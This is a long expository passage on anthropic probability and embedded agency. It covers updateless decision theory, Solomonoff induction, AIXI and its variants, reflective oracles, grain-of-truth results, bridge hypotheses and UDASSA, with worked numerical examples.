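A copy might be curious about the coin even when it has no ticket to buy, and a scientist wants to know how strongly an observation supports a theory. Dai replies that accurate prediction can itself be the goal. In his example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best policy always gives the proportion of red balls left, which is the same probability that conditioning would give. It starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball is drawn.

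When there are copies, this goal brings back the original dispute. Suppose each copy in the server example gives heads probability q and is scored in the same way. If we add the scores within each world, the best policy maximises 1/2 × ln q + 3/2 × ln(1 − q), so q is 1/4. If we average them instead, q is 1/2.

A bet on experiences can produce yet another number. Let each copy choose between a pleasant experience if the coin landed heads and the same experience with chance p, independent for each copy. Suppose repeating the experience in another copy adds no value, so all that matters is whether at least one copy has it. The first option then succeeds with probability 1/2, and the second with probability 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)³). They are equally good when p is about 0.32. If probabilities were just the odds at which a copy is indifferent between bets, this copy's probability of heads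 would be 0.32, which neither halfers nor thirders accept.

Results like this have led some recent writers to stop giving probabilities in cases of copying and simulation, and to ask only which decision is at stake. Armstrong goes nearly as far, calling probability "the wrong tool" for these cases. He argues that the usual grounds for assigning probabilities fail here, because betting arguments depend on how much the copies value one another and our intuitions evolved in a world without duplication. Adlam's view that purely self-locating probabilities only encode goals leads to a similar conclusion.

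Critics answer that believing is different from caring. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because of what they have seen, not because they care more about worlds in which it does. A commenter on Dai's post about the driver concedes that updateless decision theory isn't very satisfying as an account of belief, because it never computes the probability of being at the first junction.

This dispute affects cosmology more than ordinary science. If two theories imply the same number of observers, adding observers' scores and averaging them lead to the same probabilities, so an experiment supports the same theory under both methods. The two methods give different probabilities when one theory implies far more observers, as in the presumptuous philosopher case. Infinite populations also remain difficult. Armstrong notes that his theory has no built-in problem with them if utilities are bounded,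 but the total winnings of infinitely many copies have no bound.

### The weights on worlds

In the bets on the copied program, a fair coin fixed the weights of the two worlds, but a designer has no such basis for weighting different laws of nature. Dai suggests that a general agent's list might have to include every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them exist. He treats the weights as part of the agent's preferences. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences amount to a probability and a utility function for each world.

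We can't determine a world's weight from the agent's choices alone, because doubling the weight and halving every difference in utility within that world leaves the agent's ranking of policies unchanged. Some defenders of updateless decision theory therefore interpret the weights as how much the agent cares about each world. The designer still has to choose the weights under either interpretation.

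A mistake in the weights can also be harder to correct than it would be for an agent that conditions. Suppose the coin in the counterfactual mugging has heads on both sides, but the designer's list treats it as fair and leaves out two-headed coins. An agent that conditions on heads keeps its $100, while Dai's agent pays for a reward it could never have received, and seeing the coin land heads doesn't change its decision.

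## Taking every computable world as a possibility, with the agent inside it

A designer who lists the possible coins by hand may leave out the two-headed one. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids such gaps by giving weight to every world that a computer could simulate. These include worlds with a fair coin, a two-headed coin, or any coin whose bias follows a computable rule. But none of these worlds contains the predictor itself, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to include it.

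### Programs and their lengths

Each of the predictor's hypotheses is a program that prints a sequence of bits. A program is itself a string of bits, and it runs on a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program (which universal machine to use is a further choice). The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits in its program. A program p of length l(p) gets a weight of 2^(−l(p)), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The probability that the sequence begins with a string x is then

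M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is the *universal prior*. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. No program in the language can be the beginning of another, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1.

Suppose that only three programs print a sequence beginning with 0101. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.)

| What the program prints | Length in bits | Weight | Share after 0101 | Share after 010101 |
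|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 in turn, forever | 10 | 1/1,024 | 8/11 | 8/9 |
| 0101, then only 1s | 12 | 1/4,096 | 2/11 | 0 |
| 010101, then only 1s | 13 | 1/8,192 | 1/11 | 1/9 |

After 0101, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 9/11. If the next two bits are 0 and 1, the second program is ruled out, and the probability that the following bit is 0 is 8/9. The third program has fit the data so far as well as the first, but it has one eighth of the weight because it is three bits longer.

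A hypothesis can also be probabilistic. A short program can give each result of a thousand coin tosses a probability of 1/2, even though no short program prints the exact results. Soares cites a theorem, proved by Solomonoff in 1978, that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones if a computable probability distribution generates the bits.

Convergence is also fast when the world is simple. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence exactly. The program's starting weight is 2^(−1,000), so the general limit on a Bayesian's losses implies that the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits over the whole infinite sequence. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

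No computer can run this predictor, because some programs go a very long time without printing their next bit, and there is no general method for determining whether they ever will. A computer can only approximate the universal prior from below, by running more programs for longer and adding their weights as they print the right bits.

### AIXI and its missing body

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent called *AIXI*. On each turn AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis ν is now a program that takes the actions so far and gives probabilities for the next percept. AIXI's probability for a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

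ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all such environments ν,

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI then chooses the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward.

AIXI has beliefs about percept histories and takes its actions as given. If there are two possible actions and two possible percepts each turn, there are four possible action sequences over two turns, and for each one AIXI has a separate probability distribution over the four possible percept sequences. It assigns a probability to the second percept being a 1 if it goes left twice, but not to its going left twice.

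AIXI is therefore a *Cartesian agent*, one that is separate from its environment and connected to it only by inputs and outputs. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her. A real AI system is an *embedded agent*, a part of the world it reasons about.

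Soares illustrates the difference with a game. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize easily, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a very long calculation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys every prize if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how much the agent calculates, while AIXI's hypotheses receive only the action it finally sends. Two agents could send the same action and get different rewards because one calculated much more, and no program on AIXI's list could represent this directly.

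### A world bigger than its predictor

AIXI's list also leaves out worlds that no program can compute, such as a world whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. This omission matters because a world that contains AIXI is uncomputable too. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI.

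This problem comes from choosing actions. Solomonoff's predictor is on its own list, because that list includes everything a computer can approximate from below. But to choose between two actions, AIXI has to determine which has the higher expected reward. A computer's estimates of the two expected rewards keep changing as it runs more programs, and it may never be able to determine which will end up higher.

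Limiting the agent to programs it can run doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers a predictor that includes only programs shorter than some length and allows each one at most t steps per turn. To make a prediction, it has to run all of them, which takes more than t steps. Any world that contains the predictor must carry out those steps too, so the predictor excludes that world and "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

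Suppose the predictor runs 500 programs for 1,000 steps each per turn. It then needs about 500,000 steps per turn, and so does any program that computes the world containing it, which puts that world over the limit. Raising the limit to 500,000 steps would include that world, but the predictor would then need 250 million steps per turn, and the world containing it would again be over the limit.

The argument rules out exact simulations of the predictor's world. A program that needs less computation might still predict the same observations well, much as Newton's theory works for bridges, so a limited predictor can still do well in practice. But it can't be right about what kind of world it is in. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a general feature of embedded agents, because their models have to fit inside the world they describe. Soares concluded that such an agent must reason about worlds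 it can't compute. He knew of no satisfactory theory of how to do that when he wrote, a year before the paper on logical induction.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to include the agent's behaviour is to treat its actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole alternating series of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis is a program that prints both. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on having taken it and predicts what will follow. Each action now shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it.

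Joint AIXI is still not on its own list of possibilities, because no program can complete Joint AIXI's comparisons between actions. Solomonoff's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn. Wyeth and Hutter ask what it can learn in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the next percept. The history is then a series of matching pairs, such as 11 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor can fail on a series of this form. For some uncomputable choice of the first bits, the probability it assigns to the correct second bit keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1, however many pairs it has seen. Wyeth and Hutter treat the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a percept, so the failure carries over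 to joint AIXI.

If that fixed number were 0.9, a hundred such drops would bring the probability of the whole series of percepts below 0.00003, and it would keep falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way because it takes the actions as given, so the program that copies them predicts every percept perfectly and never loses weight. In joint AIXI, a program has to predict the actions too. If it copies perfectly but treats each action as a coin toss, its probability for the history halves on every turn, so programs that happen to fit the latest actions can catch up with it.

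Wyeth and Hutter's positive result is that, with a correction called *normalisation*, joint AIXI's probability for the actual percept converges to 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The correction is needed because the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, since some of the programs that have printed the history so far will print nothing more. Suppose 1 has probability 0.6, 0 has probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to programs that print nothing more. Normalisation divides the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14.

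The copying environment is deterministic, so this result also covers it. Together, the two theorems imply that the missing probability in the failure goes to programs that print the history so far and nothing else, rather than to the wrong percept. An uncorrected joint AIXI facing the adversary keeps giving non-negligible weight to the possibility that its history is about to end.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments, though the question is open. They also don't know whether the failure would ever occur in practice, because joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause it.

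### An agent that predicts itself

*Self-AIXI*, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about its environment and about which policy it is following. It plans only its next action. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

This can have the same effect as planning much further ahead. If the agent keeps choosing the best next action, it can learn to predict that it will do so. Its estimates then assume one step of good planning in the future, so choosing well now gives two steps. Once it learns to predict those two steps, choosing well gives three. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI.

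One of those assumptions is that the agent's real policy has positive weight in its beliefs about itself. They didn't show how to meet this assumption, which is an instance of the grain of truth condition. It is hard to meet because the policy depends on the beliefs that are supposed to include it.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised the same difficulty for games in 1993. Suppose player A has a list of strategies that B might use, and works out the best response to them. If A's strategy isn't on B's list, someone could add it. But that changes B's beliefs, so B's best strategy may change to one that isn't on A's list.

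Some lists avoid this loop. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players can cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other's strategy is to cooperate until some round and then defect forever, starting earlier if anyone defects before then. If a player is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, her best plan is to start in round 9, which is also a strategy of this kind. This list contains a grain of truth, but it works only for one game that both players already know.

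The list of strategies has to be large enough to contain the best strategies that result from it, yet small enough for a prior to give every strategy on it positive weight. A list of every possible strategy is too large, because there are uncountably many.

### Reflective oracles

Listing every computable strategy isn't enough either, because the best response to a prior over all of them may be uncomputable, as happened with AIXI. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano got around this in 2015 by adding an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions in a single step. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine T outputs a 1 greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

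The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never output a 1, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output a 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case where random answers are allowed. Logical inductors avoid a similar paradox by making traders respond gradually to prices.

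An agent with a reflective oracle can find any machine's output probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, which takes ten questions to narrow to a width of about 0.001. It can also ask which of two actions has the higher expected reward, a comparison that AIXI needs and no ordinary program can complete. If the expected rewards are equal, a random answer does no harm. A machine with the oracle can therefore carry out the best policy, so that policy is already on the list of such machines.

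*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used this to build a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and completed the proof. The class in the 2025 paper includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. If players with such priors repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, they end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch strategies.

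When the players don't know the game, the guarantee applies to agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes it explore more than an agent that always takes the action that looks best.

Wyeth and colleagues also use reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth about its own policy. But this isn't enough to make it choose well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some choices of universal machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never comes to act as well as its beliefs about the environment would allow. The same is true of any such agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) had argued for this failure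 a few months earlier, without a rigorous proof.

An agent can make correct predictions and still choose badly. Suppose an agent lives in a room that gives a reward of 1 per turn. A corridor gives no reward, but it leads to another room that gives 10 per turn. The agent wrongly believes that if it entered the corridor, it would turn back. Entering then seems to lose a reward of 1 for no gain, so the agent stays where it is. All its predictions about what happens are correct, and it never tests the wrong one. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but a longer corridor would bring the problem back. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit avoid this failure.

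### A prior over whole universes

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but its beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about everything else, so learning what it does doesn't change its predictions of what other agents do. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by giving their agents a prior over *universes*, programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. Like joint AIXI, such an agent updates on both, but oracles let its prior include universes that contain the agent.

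If the agent takes action a after history h, the new weight of a universe λ is

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability that λ gave to the action, and ρ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over all universes, weighted by w(λ | h). The agent then updates on the percept in the same way. This formula fails if ρ(a | h) is zero, so an agent that was certain it would not take an action could not work out what would follow from taking it. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every history to have positive probability, a condition that they call a *grain of uncertainty*.

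The agent computes the expected reward for each action, conditional on taking it, and picks the best, rather than following its prediction of its own action. If its beliefs about itself were independent of its beliefs about its surroundings, this would lead to the same choices as Self-AIXI's method or AIXI's, depending on how far ahead it plans. Everything new about these agents comes from the connection between those beliefs.

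For example, suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice, and a 20% chance that the other player's choice is an independent coin toss. Before deciding, it thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
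| This agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| This agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it conditions on defecting, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the agent therefore cooperates. If its beliefs about itself and the other player were independent, it would assign probability 1/2 to the other player cooperating, whatever its own action. It would then expect a reward of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the chance of a shared program exceeds 1/2.

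This is evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. They argue that an embedded agent's decision is one of the events in its universe, and that ignoring what the decision indicates about similar agents discards evidence. The causal theorist can accept that the choice is evidence and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, so the framework formalises one side of the dispute without settling it.

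### Why shorter programs favour similar agents

The 80% in this example was an assumption. But a prior based on program length always creates some connection between an agent and its surroundings, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe that contains it and an unrelated agent of the same complexity takes about 2,000 bits. If the second agent is a copy, the description can reuse the first 1,000 bits and add perhaps 20 to say so. Meulemans and colleagues measure the *degree of functional similarity* between a policy π and its environment ν as

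S = log₂ [w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

When S is zero, the prior treats the two as independent. Roughly, S is the number of bits saved by describing them together, here 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,020 = 980. They prove that for every universal machine, the universal prior connects policies and environments, and that for any bound, some pairs have a similarity above it.

The agent doesn't necessarily start out believing that the other player is a copy. A similarity of 980 bits means that this particular pair is far more likely than if the prior had chosen the two independently. But the second agent might run any of an enormous number of other programs, which together can easily outweigh the copy. In this example, the extra 20 bits alone reduce the copy's weight by a factor of about a million. The agent may need evidence, such as learning that one company trained both systems, before the connection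 is strong enough to make it cooperate.

Connected beliefs can also make a mistake harder to correct. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI-like agent can hold a *dogmatic belief*, for instance that any departure from its current policy will lead to disaster. The agent then never departs from the policy, so it never learns that the belief is false. An embedded agent can get stuck in another way, by treating a departure as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

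Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, provided they have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. In such an equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best by its own beliefs and closely predicts what it goes on to see. But they also prove that in general environments, any set of deterministic policies can be part of such an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about the actions no agent takes, so reaching one doesn't show that the agents are doing well. Thompson sampling might help, but random exploration can also damage or disable the agent.

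### The reflective universal inductor

A grain of truth about whole universes requires a list that contains universes whose agents use that same list. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide one. They also introduce an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, whose oracle answers questions about a single predictor: "Given this history, is the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The predictor is a weighted average over all machines of a certain kind,

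ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−K(M)) × λ_M(h), summed over the machines M,

where λ_M(h) is the probability that M prints the history h. The machines may consult the oracle, so their behaviour depends on ρ, which is itself an average of their behaviour.

It isn't obvious that any predictor satisfies this circular definition. Suppose there are only three machines. One has weight 1/4 and always prints a 1, and another has weight 1/4 and always prints a 0. The third has weight 1/2 and queries the oracle about whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is greater than 1/2. It prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the probability would be 1/4, and if it always answered no, the probability would be 3/4, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

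Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle and predictor also exist for the full, infinite collection of machines, for any universal prior that a computer can approximate from below. They don't know whether each prior has only one solution. In every universe on the list, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
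| What its oracle knows | how any machine on the list behaves | what one predictor expects |
| Machines that never finish | the oracle assigns their probability to outputs arbitrarily | add nothing to the prediction |
| Questions a machine may ask | no limit | a limit for each bit, which the machine sets before asking |
| Priors | agents can have different ones | all agents share one |

Because of the limit on questions, an agent using the inductor can't plan exactly over an infinite future, but it can plan further ahead and more accurately as time goes on. Universes that contain such agents are still on the list of possibilities.

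### What the oracle does for free

Both constructions depend on unlimited computation. Soares's predictor left out its own world because running all its hypotheses took more steps than any of them was allowed. An oracle avoids this by doing unlimited work in what counts as one step. A short program can then describe a world that contains the agent, and that world can still be among the agent's hypotheses. The zero-probability argument still applies to a real computer, which has to carry out every step.

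Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the oracle's answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an important advantage because it suggests a method that an actual computer could run for any length of time. But the program gives no measure of how close its current answers are, so their accuracy isn't guaranteed at any particular time. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth, and say it is unknown whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

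The agents also have to consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the answers to "what will you do if you expect me to do this?" fit together before the agents meet. Systems that two companies trained separately would have no shared oracle. The framework also doesn't yet cover an agent that rewrites its own program or goals.

Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in language models that act as agents, since these also predict a mixed series of observations and actions. Such a model learns by adjusting its parameters to fit large amounts of data, rather than by updating an explicit prior over universes. Whether this training can approximate the ideal predictor is an open problem.

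Each of these universes is a program that prints one agent's actions and percepts in order, so the list already settles which events count as that agent's inputs and outputs. Even with unlimited computation, the universes are not yet physical worlds with an agent somewhere in them. Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 by modeling the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this may capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring's model would also need a bridge rule to turn a description of the machine's memory into what the agent observes.

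## Linking a physical world to what one observer sees

An agent can't predict what it will see from a complete record of a machine's memory alone, because the agent's data come in a different form. A camera outputs colours, for example, while a physical theory describes fields and particles. A bridge rule connects the physical description to the data. An agent that doesn't know which bridge rule is correct can assign a probability to each candidate, called a *bridge hypothesis*.

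### Tiles and colours

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that receives a stream of colours and has to predict the next ones. So far it has received cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M) in four groups: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white or grey tiles that change according to fixed laws. It also supposes that each group of colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

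In the third group, the northern colour changes from yellow to cyan. Cai has two ways to explain this.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge rule | black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | the same, except that grey looks cyan in the north |
| What happened in the north | the tile turned black | the tile turned grey |
| Laws of the grid | neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with extra rules for when tiles turn black or white | neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

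Both hypotheses fit the data so far, but they predict different future colours. A has the simpler bridge rule and B has the simpler physics, so Cai has to weigh the complexity of both parts together. Bensinger describes what happens if only one part counts. If complicated bridge rules carry no penalty, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridge rules have to be as simple as possible, the world must consist of objects shaped just like the agent's experiences.

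A designer could avoid the problem by building in one bridge rule that the AI treats as certain. Bensinger objects that no designer knows for certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, so the AI could be certain of a false rule. The hardware may also change. If someone replaced Cai's northern sensor, a fixed rule could make Cai misread every later signal from the north.

Bridge rules can also cover the agent's own machinery. If an agent senses how much memory it is using, it learns that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory.

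### Why a complete description predicts nothing

Correct laws and a correct bridge rule still don't specify where the agent is. Like Lewis's two gods, an agent could know every impersonal fact about its world without knowing which position it occupies. It then couldn't predict what it will see next.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that as theories posit larger worlds, their predictive power eventually falls to zero unless they also specify the observer's location. In an extreme case, a very short program prints every finite string of bits, shortest first. Its output includes a perfect record of everything I have seen, but also records that match mine up to now and continue in every possible way. The program explains nothing, because picking out a particular 1,000-bit record requires giving its position in the list, which takes about 1,000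 bits.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states Hutter's remedy as a rule to minimise the combined length of the theory of the world and the instructions for finding the observer in it. The program that prints everything does badly under this rule because the instructions for finding the observer in its output are as long as the data.

### UDASSA

UDASSA turns this rule into a probability distribution. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, suggested making the probability of an observer-moment proportional to its universal prior. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, described the idea as combining the *universal distribution* with the *absolute self-selection assumption*, hence the name. The AI researcher Paul Christiano independently arrived at the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011).

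The method has three steps:

1. Encode an observer-moment as a string of bits x, for instance by recording the state of a brain in some standard format.
2. Give x its weight under the universal prior, counting only the programs that print x and then stop.
3. Treat your present observer-moment as a random pick from all observer-moments, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

Finney suspected that most of the weight for observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part computes a universe. The second, called the *locating program* or *locator*, finds the observer in that universe and prints the observer's state. If the parts have lengths W and L, the program has weight 2^(−(W + L)).

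Suppose that two such programs both print my present observer-moment.

| | World program | Locator | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 200 bits | 40 bits | 240 bits | 2^(−240) |
| World 2 | 210 bits | 20 bits | 230 bits | 2^(−230) |

World 1's program is ten bits shorter than world 2's, which alone would favour world 1 by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. But its locator is 20 bits longer, which favours world 2 by 2²⁰, or about a million, to 1. Together, these differences favour world 2 by 1,024 to 1.

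A commenter on Christiano's post objected that this method should lead to solipsism, since an experience by itself ought to take fewer bits to describe than an experience together with a universe. Christiano replied that a direct description of a brain's state is very long, and that a much shorter description can produce the same state by giving some simple laws and a location. This is plausible for someone who has seen much of a lawful world. The commenter doubted that it holds for everyone, and asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics was really implicit in the mind of Socrates, or of a cow.

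### Infinitely many observers

No distribution gives infinitely many positions equal probability, but locators give them unequal weights that have a finite total. Suppose a universe contains infinitely many copies of me, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the locator has to state the copy's number in binary. It also has to mark where the number ends. One standard code uses 1 bit for the number 1, 3 bits for each of the numbers 2 and 3, 5 bits for each of the numbers from 4 to 7, and so on. The total weight is

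1/2 + 2 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/32 + … = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The first copy has half the weight, so adding infinitely many others only doubles the total. A theory with infinitely many observers would therefore gain a factor of at most two over an equally simple theory with one, which is too little for the presumptuous philosopher to choose between them without the experiment.

UDASSA deals with Boltzmann brains in a similar way. Suppose my ordinary self has a 500-bit locator, and a Boltzmann brain in exactly my state forms by chance in one region out of every 2^100,000. The weights of all the regions add up to at most 1, so the expected total weight of the regions with such a brain is at most 2^(−100,000), even if infinitely many regions have one. My ordinary self has a vastly larger weight of 2^(−500). A locator could search for the brain instead of giving its address, but it would have to include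 a description of my state, which is also very long.

In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney predicted from this scheme that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, because a bigger universe requires longer locators. He also predicted that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the whole future than are alive today. The last prediction resembles the doomsday argument, so UDASSA doesn't necessarily avoid the troubling conclusions that other rules lead to.

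Finney also saw a problem with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. A locator would have to specify which branch the observer is in, which could take an enormous number of bits. He considered whether the apparent randomness of quantum events might come from a short program, which would keep the description small but make the universe deterministic.

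### Copies and easily located observers

Finney held that "copies count", because each extra copy gives programs another way to print the same observer-moment. How much each copy adds depends on the locator. In the case of the program running on one server or three, suppose the world programs for Heads and Tails are equally long.

| How the locator picks out a copy | H1 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
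| By server number, with equally long codes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| By a random choice among the running copies | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| By server number, with the code described above | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability of heads is 1/4 in the top row, as under SIA, and 1/2 in the middle row, as under SSA. In the bottom row it is 0.4, and a copy that learns the coin landed tails assigns probability 2/3 to being on server 1, only because the number 1 has a short description. The wiki article *UDASSA* describes the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. Heads has probability 1/3 if all three awakenings take the same number of bits to locate, and 1/2 if each of the two tails awakenings takes one more bit than the heads awakening.

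UDASSA also gives more weight to observers who are easier to locate. If my locator is k bits shorter than yours, I have 2^k times your weight, even though we live in the same world and are equally real. Being near a landmark such as a huge black hole might shorten a locator, though describing the landmark also takes bits.

Christiano thought it was an advantage that the weight depends on how a mind is built. He imagined a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person and then splits into two computers, each a single atom thick. If we count minds, we have to say when one person became two. Under UDASSA, two equally short locators already point to the thick computer, one for each layer. After the split, each points to a separate computer, so the total weight stays the same.

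But this also implies that a simulated person on a thick computer has twice the weight of the same person on a thin one. Dai asked whether such a person would be indifferent between moving to a thin computer and tossing a coin to decide whether to be shut down. One reply is that a locator could find the computer once and then follow the computation, without pointing to individual atoms. Removing a layer of the computer would then hardly change the locator's length.

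### Objections to UDASSA

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it hard to believe that the length of a locator could affect who someone is likely to be. Suppose that identical people wake up in rooms 1 and 2, and that the code above makes room 1 four times as likely. Each of them should then accept a bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $2 in room 2, since it seems to be worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $2 = $0.40. But if both accept, they lose $1 between them every time. One could say instead that the weights measure how much we care about each person, but Carlsmith answers that caring less about someone because of a room number looks like prejudice. There is a good reason to accept unequal weights when there are infinitely many people, since equal probabilities that are ordinary numbers can't then add up to 1. This doesn't justify unequal weights for two rooms.

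Carlsmith's other main objection is that nobody knows what the shortest locators are. The copied-program table gives three answers, one for each of three assumed locators, and the shortest locator might be none of these. The shortest program might not even have separate parts for the world and the observer. We could respond by treating people in the same world as equally likely whenever we can't tell whose locator is shorter, but then our answer would depend mostly on the principle of indifference. We also still wouldn't know how to compare Heads with Tails.

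It is also unclear why I should be a person rather than a particle, which is presumably easier to locate. Finney considered only objects with roughly our nature and complexity. Other rules for self-location also assume that I am an observer, so this problem isn't unique to UDASSA, but Finney's restriction brings back a kind of reference class.

Dai himself gave up the scheme. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* reprints his thought experiment about a scientist who has uploaded your mind to a computer. The scientist throws a ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. Your family receives money if you correctly guess whether it landed on 0. If every copy has equal weight, you should think that it landed on 0 with probability 91/100. But Dai would guess that it didn't land on 0, because the family then gets the money in nine cases out of ten. He concluded that what matters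 is the weight of the outcomes he cares about, not the weight of his own observer-moment.

Commenters offered two replies. The first is that the family is paid only once however many copies guess correctly, so the best guess can differ from the more probable result. Bets and beliefs separated in the same way when operators honoured one ticket per run. The second is that picking out one of 90 clones takes about log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 extra bits, so the copying may not raise the total weight, and the probability of a 0 may stay at 1/10.

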